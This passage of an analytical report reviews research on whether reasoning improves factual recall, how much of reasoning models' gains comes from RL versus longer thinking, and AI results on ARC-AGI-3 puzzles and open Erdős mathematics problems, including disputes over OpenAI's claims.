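Calderon and Gekhman, with their colleagues, found that thinking improves recall, while Zhao and colleagues found that it usually doesn't. The main reason is that they made different comparisons. The first two groups compared no thinking with some thinking, and Zhao and colleagues' main experiment compared some thinking with more. In an additional test, Zhao and colleagues also switched thinking off entirely. These are their results on SimpleQA:

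| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | False, thinking off | False, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

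GPT-5's accuracy doubled with an average of 477 tokens of reasoning. When the researchers let it write about ten times as much, a score that combines its correct and false answers stayed at around 52%. Brief reasoning appears to be enough to retrieve most of the facts that reasoning can retrieve. Many of the facts the model still misses are probably not in its weights, so the ceiling on arbitrary facts applies to them and more reasoning can't help.

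Switching thinking off may also make models look worse at direct recall than they are, because a model trained to reason before answering is in an unfamiliar situation when it has to answer at once. Gekhman and colleagues controlled for this with their single-phrase test, but the other comparisons with thinking on and off lacked this control, so they probably overstate how much the thinking itself contributes.

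Thinking did not improve the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models in the table, but Gekhman and colleagues found that it nearly doubled the number of SimpleQA-Verified questions that the larger Qwen3-32B could answer. The larger model may have stored more of the facts, but the two studies also scored answers differently. Gekhman and colleagues counted a question as answerable if any of up to 100 attempts succeeded, while Zhao and colleagues graded one answer and told the model to abstain if unsure. A fact that the model recalls once in 50 attempts counts fully under the first method but hardly at all under the second. Someone who can check the answers could use such a fact, but an ordinary user would rarely see it.

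The format of the test also affects how much thinking helps. Wang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step raised reasoning scores for 14 of their 16 models but factual scores for only 9, with no statistically significant change in factual scores overall. Their factual tests were multiple choice. Models can often recognize a fact that they can't produce unaided, so thinking helps less when the answer is among the options.

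### A small model that looks things up

If models need many parameters because they store facts, a developer could build a smaller model that leaves out most facts and looks them up instead. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed such a model in 2025 and called it a "cognitive core". It would keep the ability to reason and use tools but give up most encyclopaedic knowledge. It would have perhaps a few billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Karpathy has also suggested that memorized knowledge may hold models back because it leads them to rely on their training data.

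Something close to the first half of this idea already exists. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 65% of a set of competition mathematics problems but answered only 13% of the trivia questions. GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 13 times as many parameters, scored 81% and 60%. The smaller model was therefore 16 points behind in mathematics and 47 points behind in trivia. However, DeepSeek had distilled the small model from a much larger one. A cognitive core might likewise have to be distilled from a model that knows many facts, even if it doesn't need those facts afterwards.

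There is less evidence on the second half, looking things up. GPT-5 mini benefited from thinking harder when Zhao and colleagues gave it a search tool, though it still declined to answer 39% of the questions. The test had only 200 questions and did not include a larger model, so it can't show whether a small model with search can replace a large one. Ma and Hewitt note that other researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to search while they reason, which might improve these results.

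A model that depends on lookup has to detect when it lacks a fact. Calderon and colleagues point out the same difficulty with thinking, which is worth the extra computation only when direct recall would fail, and a model can't easily tell when it would. GPT-OSS-20B became more confident in a wrong date the longer it thought, and it might not have searched for the date even with a search tool available.

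A model also has to recognize which facts matter. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) gave six models short descriptions of patients and clinical trials and asked whether various conclusions followed. In one example, a patient with severe kidney disease was taking metformin, a diabetes drug that is dangerous for people with that condition. The models were right 92% of the time when asked directly whether such facts were true, but 25% of the time when they had to judge a conclusion that depended on those facts, such as whether the patient would benefit from the treatment.

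Jullien and colleagues take this as a failure of reasoning, but it could also be another failure of recall, since the easier test gave the model the relevant fact and the harder one did not. The study has only ten examples for each of four kinds of task, and the models are now old. Some of the marking is also debatable, because an unsafe dose of metformin may still lower a patient's blood sugar. Even so, a doctor who had never heard that metformin can harm people with kidney disease would have no particular reason to look it up. A cognitive core would need enough medical knowledge in its weights to suspect a problem, and it isn't clear how few parameters could hold that much knowledge for every field.

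## How much of the gain in reasoning models comes from longer thinking

On factual questions, models get most of the benefit of thinking from a few hundred tokens of reasoning. In mathematics and science, they keep improving as they write more, and the reasoning models that companies began releasing in late 2024 write far more than earlier models did. These reasoning models also went through a new stage of reinforcement learning (RL), which can raise scores both by improving a model's answers at the length it already writes and by teaching it to make good use of much longer reasoning.

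A company pays for training once, but it pays for a long chain of reasoning every time someone asks a question. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that longer reasoning would also reduce the number of copies of the model the company could run at once.

### Dividing up the gain

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to measure each source separately. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. He compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. The research group Epoch AI had already tested both, and had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet several different allowances for thinking. Ord's method has four steps:

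1. Plot the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a scale where each equal step multiplies the tokens by the same factor. The points lie close to a straight line.
2. Find the older model's token count on this line and read off the score that the reasoning model would get with answers of that length.
3. Subtract the older model's actual score. The difference is what RL added without any extra thinking.
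4. Credit the rest of the improvement, up to the reasoning model's best score, to longer answers.

| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

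On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. The 28-point gain from that increase works out to roughly 19 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. GPQA Diamond was the benchmark where longer answers accounted for the smallest share of the gain, perhaps because its questions depend more on knowing some science.

The straight line is least reliable near 0% and 100%, because scores can't go past those limits, and this matters most on the mock AIME. When Ord tried S-shaped curves instead, longer answers still contributed much more than RL did at a fixed length. He also assumes that Anthropic didn't improve the underlying model in other ways before applying RL. If it did, some of the 6 points on MATH would have come from those improvements, and RL's share would be even smaller.

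A deeper difficulty is that the result depends on which change comes first. Let B be the older model's score, R the reasoning model's score, n the shorter length and N the longer one. Ord divides the total gain like this:

R(N) − B(n) = [R(n) − B(n)] + [R(N) − R(n)]

The first bracket is the effect of RL and the second is the effect of longer answers. It would be just as correct to lengthen the older model's answers first and apply RL afterwards:

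R(N) − B(n) = [B(N) − B(n)] + [R(N) − B(N)]

The older model might gain only 4 points on MATH from 30 times as many tokens, because it had never learned to check its work or try a second approach. Longer answers would then account for 4 of the 34 points and RL for the other 30. Ord had no measurement of the older model's score with that many tokens, so his data can't rule this out, and he says RL taught the newer model to use long answers productively. RL and longer thinking each make the other more useful here, so the gain can't be divided into fixed shares.

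Ord's percentages are still useful for a narrower question about cost. On MATH, a user who switches to the reasoning model but pays only for answers of the old length gets 6 of the 34 points. Getting the other 28 costs up to 30 times as much per question, whichever change caused the gain.

### Why another analysis found an even split

Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same test results in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and concluded that RL and longer thinking contributed about equally. They measured improvement by how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to get the reasoning model's score. To estimate this, they fitted a curve relating compute to scores for earlier models in the same family and read off the compute for that score.

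By this measure, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did as well on GPQA Diamond as GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have done with about nine times as much pretraining. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range of 1 to 100. If RL and longer thinking contributed equally to a tenfold gain, each multiplied the effective compute by about 3.2 (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

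Ho and Berg measured the contribution of RL by comparing the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off. Even then, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens, because it included more reasoning in its visible answer. Ho and Berg mentioned the extra tokens as a source of uncertainty, while Ord included them in the calculation.

On Ord's line for MATH, scores rise 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so doubling the tokens adds about 6 points and tripling them adds about 9. Switching from the older model to the newer one with extended thinking off would therefore add 12 to 15 points, including 6 from RL at a fixed length. Those 12 to 15 points are 35% to 44% of the total gain, much closer to half than Ord's 18%. The remaining difference may come from measuring the gain in pretraining compute instead of points.

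Both analyses leave out tasks on which reasoning models hardly improved. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models. Reasoning models also improved little on GeoBench, in which a model must work out where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suggest that the models may be limited by how well they process images, or that developers put less effort into this task than into mathematics. A lack of knowledge about particular places could also explain the small gain.

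### Ord's exchange rate between training and thinking

The comparison of the two Claude models covers only the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord asked what happens when a reasoning model gets more RL. He started from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME against RL compute, and the other plots it against the compute o1 used while answering. Each covers a roughly 100-fold range of compute.

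| What increases 100 times | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | About 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| RL compute | About 33% to 66% | 16.5 | About 4,300 times |

The last figure in the table comes from taking 33% and 66% literally. Ord instead judges that the line for RL is almost exactly half as steep as the line for thinking, or 15 points per tenfold increase. Gaining 60 points then takes four tenfold increases, so he gets 10,000. A difference of 1.5 points in the slope read from the graph therefore changes the answer by more than a factor of two. On Ord's reading, multiplying RL compute by some factor helps as much as multiplying thinking by the square root of that factor.

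Ord checked the rule against OpenAI's later models. A graph from the launch of o3 plots its training together with o1's. Scores rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1, so the rule predicts that o3 would need about a third as many tokens for the same score, and it did. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests, but this is weaker support. It fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, which Ord infers from the result.

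The graphs of RL compute may overstate how much RL itself helps. They don't show answer length, and models tend to write more as RL continues, so some of the improvement could come from longer thinking.

At first, companies could expand RL with little extra compute because they had done so little of it. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports Epoch AI's estimates that early reasoning models used 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations for RL, while the largest complete training runs of the time used over 10²⁶. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, ten times more RL multiplies the total by 5.5. According to a chart from xAI, Grok 4 had reached equal amounts by July 2025. Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before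 RL became too expensive to expand, after which most of the gains from adding compute would have to come from longer thinking.

He also estimated that matching the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute, would take 1,000 times more thinking or 1,000,000 times more RL. The figure for thinking draws partly on Jones's Hex experiments, but Jones's rate of 15 times more thinking for every tenfold increase in training gives only 225 times more thinking, and so about 50,000 times more RL. Either increase in RL would be far beyond any company's budget once RL costs as much as pretraining.

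### How reliable is the exchange rate?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra thinking usually helps more than extra RL when a model can already solve a task, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer answers. Its first objection is that a few points on graphs whose original axes had no numbers are weak evidence for the figure of 10,000. Ord's preprint reproduces a later version of the graphs with relative numbers on the axes, which confirms the hundredfold range but adds no data points.

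Epoch AI also argues that the gain from more RL depends on the training method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared methods in experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve whose steepness and ceiling varied with the method. By Epoch AI's reading, the best method improved more than twice as fast as a common one called GRPO. Ord's line for RL was half as steep as his line for thinking, so a method that doubled the RL slope would make 100 times more RL raise accuracy as much as 100 times more thinking. However, the experiments used much less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, and OpenAI may already have had a better method than GRPO.

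It is also unclear how far such curves can be extended. In the same experiments, a curve fitted to the early part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours predicted the rest well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line and an S-shaped curve both fitted its measurements almost perfectly. Predictions were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. These results give some support for drawing a line through OpenAI's points, but Ord's estimate for a GPT-sized step extends the line by a factor of a million, so even a small bend in the curve would make the estimate badly wrong.

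### How long the cost lasts

Epoch AI's other objection is that thinking gets cheaper, as it has on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to a factor of 5.2 per year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range using data from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis on the cost of running tests.

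Other methods give much faster price declines. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated how quickly the cost of reaching various scores on Artificial Analysis's combined index of AI ability fell. The median decline was a factor of 73 per year. The weighted average was about 32,000 with a group of results distorted by the very expensive o1, and 27 without that group. The price is falling quickly, but these estimates vary too much to establish the rate.

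These savings come from cheaper hardware, more efficient software, shorter reasoning and smaller models. Developers make many of the smaller models by distilling the written reasoning of larger ones. Epoch AI warns that this probably has a limit, because a very small model may never be good at a wide range of tasks. Distilled models tend to do better on tests than in other use, so the real savings may be smaller than the measured ones.

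Falling prices don't change how much of the gain Ord attributes to longer thinking, but they make the extra cost temporary. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a task whose thinking costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in two to three years. Anyone who wants the best performance today still has to pay the full cost.

### Longer tasks and more thinking per task

A larger bill doesn't always mean that a model is thinking harder. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay of February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt points out that models have also begun to do longer tasks, which cost more when people do them too. He proposes measuring the cost of AI as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. In this invented example, a person charges $100 an hour:

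| | Time a person would need | Cost of a person | Cost of AI | AI cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| New model, same effort per hour of work | 10 hours | $1,000 | $50 | 5% |
| New model, ten times the effort per hour of work | 10 hours | $1,000 | $500 | 50% |

In the second row, the AI costs ten times more only because the task is ten times longer. The company could repeat the same improvement with a 100-hour task for $500, still 5% of what a person would cost. In the third row, the model succeeds only by using much more computation per hour of human work. Another tenfold increase in that rate would make it five times as expensive as a person.

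Greenblatt suspects that most progress during 2025 was of the kind in the second row, though his graphs also use made-up data. The exception he makes is for the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably did use much more computation relative to human effort. He also expects every model to reach a point where longer tasks need disproportionately more thinking. In his example, for tasks with answers that are easy to check, a model needs eight times as much computation to do tasks twice as long. The cost of hiring a person only doubles, so the model's cost as a percentage of the person's quadruples. If it started at 5%, it would rise to 20%, then 80%, then 320%, so the task length could double only twice before a person became cheaper.

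The distinction doesn't undermine Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because both models answered the same questions, so the 30-fold increase was extra thinking on tasks of the same size. It matters when forecasters extend those figures to later progress, much of which has consisted of doing longer tasks. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that when models solved problems correctly, output length grew roughly as a power of problem size. Some growth in token use should therefore be expected as models take on bigger problems. To test whether token use is growing faster than the human work it replaces, a reader of Greenblatt's essay suggested checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

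### Tests on newer models

Ord's percentages, Ho and Berg's split and the figure of 10,000 all describe early reasoning models, built when RL was mostly a small addition to pretraining. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), by a team mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had the same token budget on a given test and could submit many answers.

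The study separated improvement into three parts, using six tests, including one on cybersecurity with a different group of models. Newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six tests, solved tasks within their reach more consistently on five, and needed fewer tokens for those tasks on four. There was no clear token saving on FrontierMath or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Longer thinking alone can't explain why newer models did better within the same budget without using more tokens, so something else must have improved as well. The comparison can't show that RL was the cause, because successive models also differ in size and pretraining.

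Extra thinking still helped a great deal on some tests. The researchers compared the results at a typical budget for each test with those at a much larger one:

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
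| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests were unlikely to show much effect because their budgets less than doubled. But on HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times larger. McFadyen and colleagues say the models may have lacked medical knowledge, but also that the automated grading or the way they ran the test could have hidden an improvement. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

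On Humanity's Last Exam, part of the gain came from guessing and checking. Models gained 15.5 points when told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when not told. Even the 8.3-point gain is inflated, because models got credit for a question if any of their submitted answers was correct.

Ruiloba Portilla looked at many more models, using published scores and token counts. With each half-year, models generally scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. How fast scores rose with extra tokens showed no consistent trend. Under Ord's rule, more RL would produce roughly this pattern, but better pretraining could too.

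The same analysis gives another estimate of how much pretraining reduces the need for thinking. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models needed about 1.6 million tokens at one level of training compute and 111,300 with ten times as much. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. A factor of 14 is very close to the 15 that Jones measured in Hex, but this may be a coincidence, because models with more training compute also tend to be newer and better designed.

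Developers' reports show how closely RL and longer answers go together in practice. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that began RL without having seen any examples of written reasoning. Its scores rose steadily over thousands of training steps, while Microsoft raised its maximum answer length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. In a graph of those scores against RL compute, some of the gain that the extra length made possible would appear to come from RL.

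RL can also make reasoning shorter. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training that rewarded correct answers but penalized long thinking. On the AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later used more again as its accuracy rose further. Meta does not say how many tokens were saved, but the result suggests that part of what Ord counted as longer thinking in early reasoning models was wasted effort that developers had not yet tried hard to remove.

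Only the developer of a current model could easily test how much of its gain comes from RL training itself and how much from longer answers. The company would train two versions of the same pretrained model, one with ten times as much RL as the other, and compare their scores at equal answer lengths.

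## Problems no one had solved: what AI systems lacked and what helped

Someone already knew the answers to most of the tests in earlier sections, so a model could have seen them, or something close, in training. That is less likely with new games and open research problems. But when a system fails at one, it can be hard to tell whether it lacked a fact, time to think, data nobody had collected, or the judgement to see what was worth doing.

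### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, built ARC-AGI-3 to need very little prior knowledge. Each of its environments is an abstract, turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to try actions, work out the rules from what changes, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among players who finished it, so a system that tries everything until something works looks inefficient.

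In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. The "provider adapter" used OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can go on using earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each reasoning setting:

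| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% without changing its weights or giving it any information about the games. Astra therefore already had the knowledge and reasoning ability it needed. With the standard harness, it was probably losing conclusions it had reached and working them out again. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, which fits this explanation. Cotton-Barratt's imagined genius had the same handicap when it had to start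 over in every session.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. But setting the effort to "none" doesn't mean that the model did little computation. With the adapter, that setting cost more than any other, perhaps because a model that doesn't plan its moves needs more of them. A game can last hundreds of turns, and a model that doesn't reason before a move can still learn from the result and use it on the next one. The 96.7% therefore doesn't measure crystallized intelligence.

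Better memory alone wasn't enough. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier test of the same two features, retained reasoning and compression. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. But TNW gives Sol's score with the standard harness as 7.8%, and tripling that gives only about 23%. Astra did far better even without the adapter, so the model itself must have improved, though we can't tell from these scores whether the cause was pretraining, reinforcement learning or something else.

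With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people. Each action gives the player a little new data, so Astra learned the rules from less data than a typical person did. It also recorded the rules in a shorthand that noted where objects were and which controls moved them.

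This is some of the best evidence that thinking can replace experience, but these games are an easy case. Their rules never change, they involve no chance, and each has a definite goal. Developers can also train models on similar games, so Astra may have had more relevant practice than the designers intended.

Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions from many subjects, depends much more on specialist knowledge. In the table OpenAI published at Astra's launch, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. This might seem to suggest that Astra is better at thinking and Fable 5.1 knows more. Neuropsychologists make a similar inference from a double dissociation, in which one patient fails a first test but passes a second and another patient does the reverse.

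Two benchmarks give only weak support for that conclusion. Stronger support would require a score for Fable 5.1 on ARC-AGI-3 under comparable conditions, and the 99.9% came from a system that OpenAI designed for its own models. The exam also doesn't test knowledge alone, because models can look things up with tools. Larger token budgets raised scores considerably in tests by McFadyen and colleagues, so the 7.8-point gap could come from better searching or longer runs. The comparison does show that a model can score almost perfectly on the games without leading on expert questions. To find out why, researchers would have to run both models on several tests of each kind, with and without search, and at several token budgets.

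### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unanswered questions when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them, and 652 were still open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom turned 68 of these conjectures into a test. Bloom chose ones that seemed interesting and difficult, and whose solution would earn a human a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, which ends after $300 or 72 hours.

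Tom Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, ran five models. Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. He then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
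| 74 | Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, including about $20,000 for the original run. The first two solutions therefore cost about $10,000 each, counting failed attempts, and the next three roughly $67,000 each. The second figure is slightly too high, because some of the money was spent solving problems 74 and 126 again.

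Larger budgets clearly helped, since every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300. Astra first disproved problem 1 during the original run. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software used Sol's prices and let Astra spend nearly twice the intended limit. Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the official score because it cost $405.

Repeating attempts helped less. Of 192 completed attempts at 61 problems, 14 succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, Astra would have solved about 13 different problems. It solved five, and ten of the 14 successes were on two of them, problems 74 and 126. All 172 attempts at the other 56 problems failed.

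Missing facts don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Astra had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski had found in an earlier test, on conjectures about number sequences, that access to this library made no difference to accuracy. The models may already have known the useful results, or those conjectures may not have required them.

Astra's proof for problem 548 suggests the same thing. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined in pairs by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, provided that n is at least k. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". In outline:

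1. Take every possible ordering of the n points and count how many points share an edge with the first one. If the graph has m edges, the counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!.
2. Suppose that the graph doesn't contain some tree with k points. An argument by induction then shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n!.
3. Combining these gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree.

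The second step is the difficult one, but it uses standard tools, counting and induction. Mathematicians had apparently missed this way of using them for more than sixty years. So both people and earlier models were probably limited by thinking rather than knowledge here.

The reason Astra failed on the other problems is harder to identify. A model can find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written solution was 18 pages long, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the written solution could cite. In such a case, the missing input is knowledge in a form that the checker accepts.

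A stronger model can sometimes solve problems that an older one doesn't, even with more attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release, which used a model not yet available to the public.

### Solutions that were already in the literature

Nobody can be sure that a problem is open, because a solution may exist in a paper that the experts haven't read. In October 2025, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten open problems from Erdős's list. Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only found published solutions, and the executive who made the claim deleted his post. The search was useful, since the list's maintainer would want to know about those papers, but the problems weren't novel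 for a system that could look up the answers. Knowledge of the literature had been missing, and searching supplied it.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, and nine mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the result. The question was famous and had many published partial results, so the model probably didn't find a finished solution that everyone else had overlooked.

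Many cases fall between these two. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, in which he spoke of the "degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". At one extreme, they explain, a model reproduces a complete solution from its training data. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in ways that can count as real research. Tao also complained in the lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Without knowing about the failures, outsiders can't estimate how often a model succeeds or how much computation each success took.

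Both of Tao's concerns apply to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026. OpenAI had said that the main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. But Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, so part of what looked like thinking in those two may have been knowledge. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 each, far below the $10,000 in Epoch AI's test. The estimate appears to leave out failed attempts and doesn't include the work of translating the solutions into Lean.

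A cleaner way to rule out copying from the literature is to use problems that someone has solved but never published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed ten such problems from their own research. Four AI systems attempted them, and thirty expert referees judged the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, which is good evidence that the systems can derive new results. However, the contributors already had short proofs for all ten, whereas an open problem may have no short proof.

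Unpublished ideas can also reach a developer in other ways. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?* reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas before spending about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied this. The dispute leaves it unclear whether the model found the approach itself or started with a large part of it.

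Tao fears that such episodes will make mathematicians more secretive. In a comment quoted by Simon Willison (2026), he says that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a massive AI effort on the same problem. If researchers keep promising directions to themselves, people and models will have less knowledge to build on.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unnamed model that had worked on Navier–Stokes. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

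If each group settles one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the 4,000 problems. This is only a rough success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of them may be wrong. The three-hour figure probably understates the time needed for each published result. If the model spent three hours on every problem, including those it failed to solve, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups.

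Mathematicians found errors almost immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that OpenAI had also corrected other papers whose mistakes undermined their conclusions. By then, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but worries about the majority that no computer has checked. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the outside group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

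A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

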